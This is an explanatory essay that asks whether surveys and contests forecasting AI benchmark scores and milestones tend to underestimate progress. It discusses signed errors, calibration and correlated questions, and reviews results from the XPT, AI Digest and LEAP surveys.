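# Do surveys about AI progress and risk err in one direction?

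## What does it mean for a forecasting survey to be biased in one direction?

For more than a decade, research groups have run forecasting surveys on artificial intelligence (AI), in which people predict when machines will manage a given task, how high AI systems will score on a given test, how widely businesses will use them, and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Planners in government and industry use these predictions, partly because they have little else to go on, so it matters how the predictions go wrong. If the errors fall about equally in both directions, it makes sense to leave wider margins, but if they are nearly always in the same direction, planners can adjust the predictions the other way.

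Until recently, nobody could check whether these surveys err in one direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts (ones whose outcome is now known) among the field's main weaknesses. Resolved forecasts are still lacking for the arrival of human-level AI, but forecasters also made many predictions with deadlines in 2024 and 2025, which have now passed.

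Most of the evidence comes from four surveys. The oldest is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The research group AI Impacts gave it to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and received 352 replies in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Its best-known question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between 2022 and 2023, the median answer moved 13 years closer, to 2047.

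In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier, mostly geopolitical, tournaments. According to the institute's review of the first resolved questions, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, organisers wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether people who forecast accurately over short periods tend to hold particular views about the long run.

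Since June 2025 the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions each month to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The smallest survey is by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to general readers. At the end of 2024 it invited anyone interested to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and several hundred people did.

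### Forecast error and its sign

Forecast error is the gap between what people predicted and what happened. To tell whether forecasts err in one direction, we have to give each error a sign that means the same thing for a test score as for a date.

| Type of question | How to compute the error | Example | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score or quantity | Outcome minus forecast | Forecast 60%, result 75% | +15 points |
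| Date | Forecast date minus actual date | Forecast 2030, happened in 2026 | +4 years |
| Probability | 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, minus the stated probability | Forecast 20%, event happened | +0.8 |

A positive error means more progress than forecasters expected or, on questions about harm, more harm. Under-forecasting means expecting less than what happened, or expecting it later, and over-forecasting is the reverse. For quantities that fall as AI improves, such as the price of running a model, the error is the forecast minus the outcome instead of the outcome minus the forecast.

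A single probability forecast can hardly ever be wrong on its own. If someone gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the error is +0.8, but events with a 20% chance do happen one time in five. Only a group of forecasts is informative. If ten events each had a 20% forecast and four happened, the errors average +0.2, the gap between 40% and 20%.

The forecast and the outcome must also be the same kind of quantity. In an early LEAP question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what share of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented that figure as the probability of rapid progress, but changed its wording after readers objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability. A candidate expected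 to get 55% of the vote, for example, may have a 90% chance of winning. The forecast's error will be the share of the panel that chooses the rapid scenario in 2030 minus 23%.

### Ways of being wrong without leaning

A forecasting survey is biased in one direction if its errors tend to have the same sign across many questions, beyond what chance and shared causes explain. Forecasts can also be poor in other ways.

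Suppose two forecasters each predict five test scores. The actual scores differ from the first forecaster's predictions by +12, −9, +4, −11 and +4 points, and from the second's by +7, +9, +8, +6 and +10. Ignoring signs, both forecasters are off by eight points on average. With signs included, the first forecaster's errors average zero, which is random error, while the second's average +8. Adding eight points to every forecast would bring the second forecaster within two points of every score but wouldn't make the first more accurate.

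Forecasters are overconfident when the ranges they give are too narrow. Suppose a panel gives, for each of twenty questions, a range it is 90% sure contains the answer. About two answers should fall outside their ranges. If eight do, four above and four below, the ranges are much too narrow, but the panel isn't biased in either direction. If all eight fall above, the ranges are probably both too narrow and too low, and widening them would make the bias harder to see without correcting it.

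Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance and seven happen, and gives ten others a 10% chance and three happen, the forecaster is poorly calibrated on both groups. But the average error is zero, because the forecasts were 20 percentage points too high for the first group and 20 points too low for the second. Poor calibration therefore doesn't show that forecasts are biased in one direction, even though forecasts with such a bias are always poorly calibrated.

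### Two tests, and what they assume

The most direct test is to average the signed errors and check whether the result is further from zero than chance would explain. If ten errors average +8 points and typically scatter by 10 points around that average, the uncertainty of the average is 10 divided by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 points. The average is then 2.5 times its uncertainty away from zero, which would seldom happen by chance.

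Averaging errors has two drawbacks. Adding points on a mathematics test to billions of dollars of revenue makes no sense unless each error is first divided by some measure of the forecasters' uncertainty. One very large error can also determine the result. Revenue, for example, can come in at five times the forecast but can never fall more than 100% short of it, so errors may average well above zero even when outcomes are as likely to land below the forecast as above it.

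Another way to measure bias is to count how many outcomes land above the median forecast. An outcome should be as likely to land above the median as below it, so about half of all outcomes should land above. The count ignores units and the size of the surprises. Suppose that nine out of ten outcomes land above their median forecasts. If each had an even chance of doing so and the questions were independent, the probability of nine or more would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. On its face, that result would be strong evidence of under-forecasting.

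Everything hangs on the word "independent", and AI questions rarely are. The same handful of systems sits most of the tests. A better training method raises scores in mathematics, programming and science within months of one another, and a forecaster who did not see it coming will be too low on all three. Statisticians handle this with an effective number of questions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

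Here n is the number of questions and r is the correlation between the errors on any two of them, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of questions is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. Nine successes in ten are then somewhat weaker evidence than two heads in two coin tosses.

A more exact calculation gives a similar result. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and have that correlation of 0.5, every count from zero to ten outcomes above the median is equally likely. Forecasters with no lean would then see nine or more outcomes above the median about 18% of the time (2 in 11), compared with 1% in the naive calculation.

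Adding questions of the same kind hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula never gives more than two independent questions, even for a thousand questions. At 0.1, ten questions are worth about five, so the result depends heavily on the correlation, which nobody has measured well. Adding respondents does not help either, because 2,778 researchers give a steadier median than fifty would, but each question still has only one outcome. Forecasts made in different years, about different things and over different periods do help, because their outcomes have more varied causes. If the forecasts still err in the same direction after several unexpected developments, the error is hard to attribute to one lucky invention.

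### Questions that close early

Counting only the questions that have already resolved is another source of bias, and it always favors yes. Many questions about AI ask whether something will happen by a deadline, such as 2030. These questions can resolve yes on any day before the deadline but can resolve no only when it arrives, so a sample of resolved questions collected before then contains too many yeses.

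Suppose forecasters give each of a hundred events a 30% chance of happening in the next ten years, and they are exactly right, with thirty happening at an even pace. After five years, fifteen events have happened and the other 85 questions are still open. The resolved questions therefore consist of fifteen forecasts of 30% that all resolved yes, and their mean error of +0.7 makes it look as if the forecasters badly underestimated change.

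The distortion is smaller in real data, but not negligible. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures it using 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events from the forecasting website Metaculus, up to August 2024. Only 35 of those events had already occurred while their deadlines were still in the future. Including them raised the frequency of positive outcomes at given forecasts by 1.47 percentage points, which shifted the calibration significantly. Such questions should make up a larger share of AI surveys, where deadlines are often decades away.

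Forecasts of dates have the same problem. If researchers expected a milestone in 2035 and it arrived in 2026, the record gains an error of +9 years. A milestone that will slip from 2035 to 2045 adds nothing to the record until 2035 has passed. So a list of milestones already reached will lean towards positive errors even if the forecasts behind it were not biased in either direction. A fairer check includes milestones that were not reached by their expected date. For the rest, it compares the number reached so far with the number that the forecasters' probabilities implied would be reached by now.

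### How well large crowds do outside surveys

*The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, 2026, later published in PNAS) is the largest test of calibration to date. It covers about one million resolved forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price serves as a probability, so a contract trading at 70 cents on the dollar implies a 70% chance. The forecasts span ten years, twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years.

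Overall, events that the platforms put at a given percentage happened at about that rate, and this was already true a quarter of the way through a contract's life. But closer analysis revealed "systematic tendencies toward over- or underestimation in highly consequential areas", according to the abstract of the published paper, which Tabarrok (2026) reproduces in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study, the platforms set probabilities too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections.

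The errors for technology were negative, meaning that the prices over-forecast and fewer events happened than they implied. We shouldn't assume the same is true of AI. Many technology contracts are about whether a company will launch a product or close a deal by a certain day, and launches and deals get delayed for reasons that have little to do with what machines can do. A crowd could easily expect too many launches and still underestimate the machines' abilities. More generally, opposite biases in different areas can cancel out in a pooled average, so good calibration overall doesn't rule out a bias on any one subject.

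Even within one area, the direction of the bias may depend on which questions people asked. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), an analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket, finds that political prices often sit too close to 50%. This timidity doesn't by itself make forecasts too high or too low overall. Suppose that events priced at 70% happen 80% of the time and events priced at 30% happen 20% of the time. Forecasts will then be too low on average if most of the contracts are favourites and too high if most are long shots, even if people think the same way in both cases. Questions about AI catastrophes are nearly all long shots, so the same timidity would make forecasts on them too high.

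The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, argues that calibration is a poor standard. In most sports one team wins and the other loses, so a market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Decker prefers the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The uninformative market would score 0.25, while a market that gave one team a 100% chance in every game and was wrong in 1% of games would score 0.01, despite being slightly less well calibrated. Decker finds that prediction markets consistently beat the other forecasts he compared them with on this measure, except sports betting, which is itself a market.

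He is right about usefulness, but the Brier score squares each error, which removes its sign. A panel can earn an excellent score even when most of its errors are in the same direction, and you can see this only by checking the signed errors. We also can't assume from the platforms' good record that AI surveys are accurate. Traders can revise a price until the day a contract closes, and on some platforms they lose money when they are wrong. Survey respondents usually answer once, often years ahead, with no money at stake.

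## Did forecasters in 2021 and 2022 foresee how fast benchmark scores would rise?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a contest to forecast AI progress. About 60 to 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would achieve by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 on each of four benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems). MATH consists of high-school mathematics competition problems, and the system has to produce the answer itself. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to fool them.

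| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The forecasters also gave ranges that they thought 90% likely to contain each result. The results for MATH and MMLU were both above those ranges, and the MATH result was far above. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that in 2021 the forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Systems fell short of the forecast only on altered images, which test robustness more than capability.

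The size and sign of the MATH error depended on a single day. The record was about 7% until 30 June 2022, the last day that counted, when Google published the results of Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. Had Google waited until July, the error would have been about −6 points, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic, though not for long. In 2021 they had forecast 21% for 2023 and 52% for 2025. Minerva came within two points of the 2025 figure three years early, and by June 2023 the record was 69.6%. Benchmark records move in jumps, so the error at any one deadline depends partly on whether a jump comes just before or just after it.

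The contest had weaknesses, since the prize money averaged only about $80 per person for each benchmark and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no limit on the ranges. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50%.

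### The second round

Two simple rules help in judging forecasts like these. The no-change rule predicts that a quantity will stay at its latest value. Weather forecasters call this persistence and, as AIP Publishing explains, use it as a reference method, predicting that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. Trend extrapolation assumes that the quantity will keep changing at its past pace. If forecasters can't beat these rules, their judgment has added nothing to what anyone could predict from the past data. The no-change rule can never overestimate a benchmark record, because a record never falls.

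In July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). He based one of his estimates for MATH on the trend in the highest score, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would reach 85.1% after another year at that pace. Because progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first big jump, he guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%.

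He made another estimate by adding up the gains he expected from known ways to improve on Minerva. Minerva answered each problem many times and took the most common answer, and a better method of choosing might add 8 points. More training data might add about 5, and better prompting 3 to 5. He allowed for larger gains from some of these and reached a median improvement of 21 points, which also gave a forecast of 71%. He put the chance of no significant progress at 12%, based on how often laboratories published new models. He settled on 73% after also considering that he had underestimated progress before and that the Metaculus crowd forecast 74%.

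| Forecast for June 2023, made in mid-2022 | MATH | Error | MMLU | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | +19.3 | 67.5% | +18.9 |
| Hypermind median in July | 64.1% | +5.5 | 72.5% | +13.9 |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | −3.4 | 82% | +4.4 |
| Trend extrapolation | 85.1% | −15.5 | 81.9% | +4.5 |
| Result | 69.6% | | 86.4% | |

The MMLU trend figure is the 2022 record plus twelve months of gains at Steinhardt's estimated pace of 1.2 points a month. Neither rule did well on both benchmarks, but Steinhardt's forecasts did. In his review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he judges the Metaculus crowd slightly better still. The Hypermind forecasters missed on MMLU again. The result fell far outside their range, even though they had a month longer than Steinhardt and could read his reasoning.

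Steinhardt also erred in both directions, forecasting scores that were slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. An unbiased forecaster might make such errors, but two questions are too few to show that he was unbiased.

Sarma and colleagues conclude from these contests that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence that researchers improved is weak. Nobody recorded their forecasts in 2021, and Steinhardt based his impression that they were even further off than the Hypermind crowd on informal conversations and his surprise at the crowd's forecasts. The second year's expert forecasts came from different people, who wrote down numbers and had a small financial incentive to be accurate. Steinhardt suspects that experts who register a forecast are more likely to be correct.

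The later rounds are harder to score because people came to disagree about which results should count. In July 2022 the Metaculus crowd expected a MATH score of 83% by June 2024, and a year later it expected 88.9%. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Some readers of Steinhardt's review objected that human contestants take these competitions without calculators. Counting the GPT-4 result would raise the record by almost 15 points, more than either of Hypermind's errors in the second round. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which drew 60 forecasters, closed in June 2025 and was scheduled to resolve that August.

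### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, so its participants made their forecasts around the time of Minerva's release. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities that AI experts and superforecasters had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which consists of multiple-choice questions on long passages of text. The fourth asked when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students.

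| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The three benchmark figures may be less bad than they look. When a question asks for a number, analysts can divide the possible answers into ranges, or bins, and check how much probability a forecaster gave the bin that contains the result. Suppose the bins for a test score are 0–10%, 10–20% and so on up to 100%. A forecaster with no idea of the answer might put 10% on each bin, and so give 10% to whatever outcome occurred. With bins half as wide, the same forecaster would have given it 5%. A low figure can therefore come from uncertainty or narrow bins. Comparing two groups on the same question makes sense, but comparing MATH with QuALITY means little unless their bins are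 equally demanding.

A probability of this kind also doesn't show whether a forecast was too low or too high. A superforecaster who put 9.3% on the bin containing the MATH result could have put the other 90.7% on lower scores, higher scores, or both. We need to know how that 90.7% was divided to tell the direction of the error.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that language models scored significantly higher on all three benchmarks than participants had anticipated. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, superforecasters in the tournament's first stage gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 MATH score would be above 55%, and the record had passed that level by June 2023. They had failed to foresee Minerva, and some may have run out of time to take account of it.

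By the final stage they had raised their forecasts. One participant cited Steinhardt's first contest and wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. They had given a 5% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed a certain level. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd, with an extra year of information, put the chance of exceeding that level at 25%. For the corresponding MMLU level, the crowd's figure was 50%.

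The forecast of Olympiad gold by 2025 can be scored directly because it was a yes-or-no question. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, so the errors are +0.91 for the experts and +0.98 for the superforecasters. Those systems all failed the last of the six problems, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, but by July 2026 several systems had a perfect score of 42 out of 42.

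However, the Olympiad result has a problem as evidence of bias, because the question could close early and would still be open if AI systems had failed in 2025. The MATH and MMLU questions had a fixed date in 2024, so they are better evidence, even though the forecast errors were less striking.

### Too much hope for hydrogen

The superforecasters expected too much progress on two of the tournament's climate questions, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that they expect too little of new technology in general. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

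The domain experts on these questions, who were climate experts and a different group from the AI experts, expected even more, with medians of $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes. In both fields, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have done better on the four AI questions because they knew more, or simply because they were more optimistic about their own field. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same ranking in more recent forecasts, where AI experts underestimated the speed of progress and superforecasters underestimated it even more.

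The climate questions also differ from the benchmark questions because one laboratory can set a benchmark record by publishing one good result, while cheap hydrogen needs factories, investors and customers. A delay in any of these raises the cost of hydrogen.

The experts' advantage disappears over all 38 resolved questions. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce.

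### Why simple rules did so well

Individual forecasters in the XPT beat neither the no-change rule nor trend extrapolation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI survey, cites an earlier long-term study in which experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. The paper also notes that performance in areas such as computer vision and game playing had followed fairly regular trends, which AI experts could use in their predictions.

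The rules' success in the XPT doesn't make them a good guide to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes it partly to the mix of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change does very well on such questions. For MATH in June 2022, it would have predicted about 7%, even further from the result than the Hypermind forecast of 12.7%. Trend extrapolation is more useful for benchmarks, but it can badly overshoot after a sudden jump, as the 2023 MATH result shows.

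The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. The medians also seemed to do better than the no-change rule, though the evidence was weak, and they did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median cancels errors that scatter in both directions, but it does little to correct a bias that most forecasters share. If 90 out of 100 forecasters expect too low a score, the median will be too low as well.

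### How much rests on a few questions

The XPT's finding about AI comes from four questions, two of which use the same benchmarks as Steinhardt's contests. If the errors on the four questions have a correlation of 0.5, the questions provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. The expert percentages may also come from very few people. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports that only five to seven AI experts answered some of the tournament's other AI questions.

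Steinhardt's first contest and the XPT produced six AI results, counting each benchmark once. Five were higher or earlier than forecasters expected, and one was lower. Even if the six were independent, unbiased forecasters would see five or more such results about 11% of the time. They are not independent, because better language models account for most of the surprises. The sizes of the errors are more informative than the count, especially on MATH, where a widely available forecast of the 2025 score was nearly right for 2022.

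A larger set of earlier forecasts provides slight evidence of the opposite error. A July 2021 study of 64 resolved questions, cited in Open Philanthropy's 2023 analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred. A reader commenting on *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question about AI, but not by enough to outweigh that study.

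The two sets of results are compatible if forecasters were roughly right about AI until 2021 and then failed to anticipate how quickly language models would improve. That one large mistake could have made many forecasts too low, even if forecasters had no general tendency to underestimate progress. If they did have that tendency, the forecasts they made after seeing scores rise this fast would also be too low.

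## Have forecasts made since late 2024 corrected the error?

If the forecasters of 2021 and 2022 made only one mistake about language models, people who had since watched those models improve should have made better forecasts. AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 in the winter of 2024–25, and its medians were close to the outcomes on most benchmarks. LEAP panelists began forecasting benchmark scores in summer 2025, when they had seen more of what AI systems could do, but their medians were far too low on two benchmarks.

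### The AI Digest survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports a survey of 421 people, which was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents could skip any question. For each of five benchmarks, the organisers explained the tasks, gave the best AI score so far and asked what the best score would be by the end of 2025. They also asked about company revenue, public concern and OpenAI's risk ratings, where the results were more mixed.

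| Benchmark | What it consists of | Record shown | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine learning problems, with 1 equal to an engineer's reference solution | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real issues to fix in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
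| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from receipts | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | Original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

The outcomes come from Epoch AI, the research organisation that built FrontierMath and analysed the survey with its organisers. The forecasters expected a great deal of progress, and most of it happened. On the four benchmarks scored in percent, predicting no change from the records when the survey opened would have been 26 to 47 points too low, or 48 on OSWorld. The forecasters' medians were too low by six or seven points on average.

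Four of the five errors are positive, which is weak evidence of under-forecasting. Two of the four are close to zero, and if the questions were independent, unbiased forecasters would still make at least four positive errors out of five about 19% of the time. The questions are not independent, which makes that result more likely.

### Why some forecasts missed

Respondents who expected very high scores on SWE-bench Verified thought that its tasks suited the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that AI companies were training their models to do well on it. They also argued that benchmark scores usually rise quickly to the top once they start climbing. Epoch AI's analyst thinks these reasons were broadly right and is puzzled that scores stopped near 81%. Faulty questions probably don't explain it, because separate analyses put them at 5 to 10% of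 the benchmark, and 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model in Epoch AI's own tests.

Some respondents may have started from too high a number. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for its reasoning model o3, but Binksmith and his co-organisers did not accept that score because it counted the best of five attempts. A programmer in an ordinary job can't use hidden tests to pick the attempt that works. The best score the organisers accepted in December 2024 was 62%, so anyone who started at 72% was about ten points too high.

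The starting number for Cybench, by contrast, was too low. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

The other half seems to come from the respondents' reasoning. In the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI found people describing how hard the tasks were without extrapolating from past scores. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark because these would attract scrutiny. That expectation about disclosure can be wrong even if the forecaster judges the technology correctly.

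On OSWorld, the more cautious respondents thought that the tasks required skill with images, which language models often lacked. Many of the tasks turned out to be possible without a graphical interface. The size of the forecast error is uncertain, because OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live data from the web. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3%, which would make the error +6.3 points instead of +12.6. The forecasters had expected AI to close most of the gap to computer science students, who completed 72.4% of the tasks, and by the revised figure AI closed the whole gap.

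The RE-Bench outcome is also uncertain because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. Newer models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them, in which case the forecast was too low.

### A lucky median on FrontierMath

The FrontierMath forecast looks like the best of the five, but this was partly luck. Its overall median of 40% combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. In December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had solved about a quarter of the problems, up from a previous record of 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 percentage points below the eventual outcome, and the median made after it was about 10 points above.

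If the survey had closed in mid-December, its FrontierMath result would have resembled the MATH result of 2022. Binksmith and his co-organisers point out that o3 had passed the early respondents' forecast for the end of 2025 before 2025 began. The later respondents then overreacted somewhat. This may be partly because OpenAI's figure for o3 came from its own tests, while Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, never measured more than 18.7% for the model. Epoch AI's analyst also forecast too high in May 2025, when he expected the record to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year.

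People who expected very rapid progress sometimes expected too much. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances quickly, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews how the project's members did in the survey. Relative to other respondents, one member did worst on SWE-bench Verified and two did worst on RE-Bench, and all three had overestimated the scores.

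### Overconfidence is a separate matter

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing each outcome, and between 127 and 149 people gave a usable range for each benchmark. The ranges contained the outcome 87% of the time for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average was 81%, so respondents who gave ranges were about as confident as they should have been on the benchmark questions.

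On individual benchmarks, forecasts can be off-centre without being overconfident, and vice versa. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, but the ranges were wide enough that 87% of them contained the outcome. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, yet nearly a quarter of the ranges did not contain the outcome.

Nicholas Carlini, a security and machine learning researcher, designed a survey of his readers around this distinction. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked roughly 30 questions. Half were yes-or-no questions, which readers answered with a probability. For the other half, they gave a numerical range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini wrote that many people he talks to hold very confident opinions about AI, and that five years earlier they would have been just as confident and completely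 wrong. That is his impression from conversation, but the survey can test it by counting how many correct answers fall outside a reader's ranges, and on which side. Carlini arranged to send participants their results every January from 2026 to 2030, so they can find out whether they were more overconfident about distant years than about near ones.

The LEAP panel offers indirect evidence that individual ranges are too narrow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed 49% of the total variance in the experts' forecasts to the uncertainty each expert expressed and 51% to disagreement between experts. The spread of a typical expert's own forecast was therefore about 70% of the spread of the whole panel's (the square root of 0.49). Unless some experts had good reason to trust themselves over their colleagues, they should have given ranges about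 1.4 times as wide. Wider ranges would not have changed their medians, though, and the medians were the clearest error on the benchmarks.

### LEAP and FrontierMath

In 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 75% in 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. According to Todd, who is a LEAP panelist, the record had reached 94% by September 2026. The experts' forecast was therefore already 19 points too low, and the public's was 44 points too low.

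However, the problems had changed in the meantime. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) explains that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them. Scores rose across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record on the main set of problems with 87%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* had reported a record of 50% on the old version. Part of the increase comes from a newer model's better mathematics and part from better marking, but the two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much comes from each.

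The errors also affect how we should read the forecasts, because a system that solves a problem gets no credit if the recorded answer is wrong. If every error had been of that kind, a flawless system would have scored only about 58% on the old version, and the experts' forecast of 75% could not have come true. The maximum score was probably higher, because not every error causes a correct answer to be marked wrong. But the panelists had no way of knowing that the maximum might be low. In autumn 2025 even Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* counted known errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate.

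The panelists' near-term forecasts are a fairer test, because everyone was still using the old version then. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and says he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The record on the uncorrected problems passed 40% by the end of 2025. So most of the panel expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than AI systems had achieved a year earlier, and the corrections don't explain the difference.

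### LEAP and LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems, and its maintainers regularly add new ones. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP panelists forecast the best score on its hardest problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

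Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. A reader commenting on the institute's report points out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, which helps explain the gap. Todd's 53% would mean eight solved, a difference of three problems, and probably comes from a different model, run or quarter's problems. The question will resolve at 33% or more, so the error is at least +19 points, or +39 if Todd's figure counts.

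With only 15 problems, luck can noticeably affect the score. Each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two correct answers. A system that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The record is also the best result from many systems, which makes a lucky high score more likely. Luck is a much less likely explanation for a score of eight out of 15, since the same system would do that well less than once in a thousand attempts.

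The reader also objected that AI as a whole had improved less than the jump from one correct answer to five suggests. When the panelists answered, four models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different problems, and GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. This is a good reason not to read too much into the 33%, but the panelists were asked to forecast the best single score, and they still got it badly wrong.

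Some panelists expected more. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030. Todd's prediction of 23% for the end of 2026 was well above the experts' median but still too low.

### LEAP and time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times human experts on a set of software tasks and then finds the task length, or time horizon, at which an AI system succeeds at a given rate. An 80% time horizon of two hours means the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

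LEAP panelists forecast this measure between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The record was 1.5 hours at the start of that period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their median forecasts.

| Group | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
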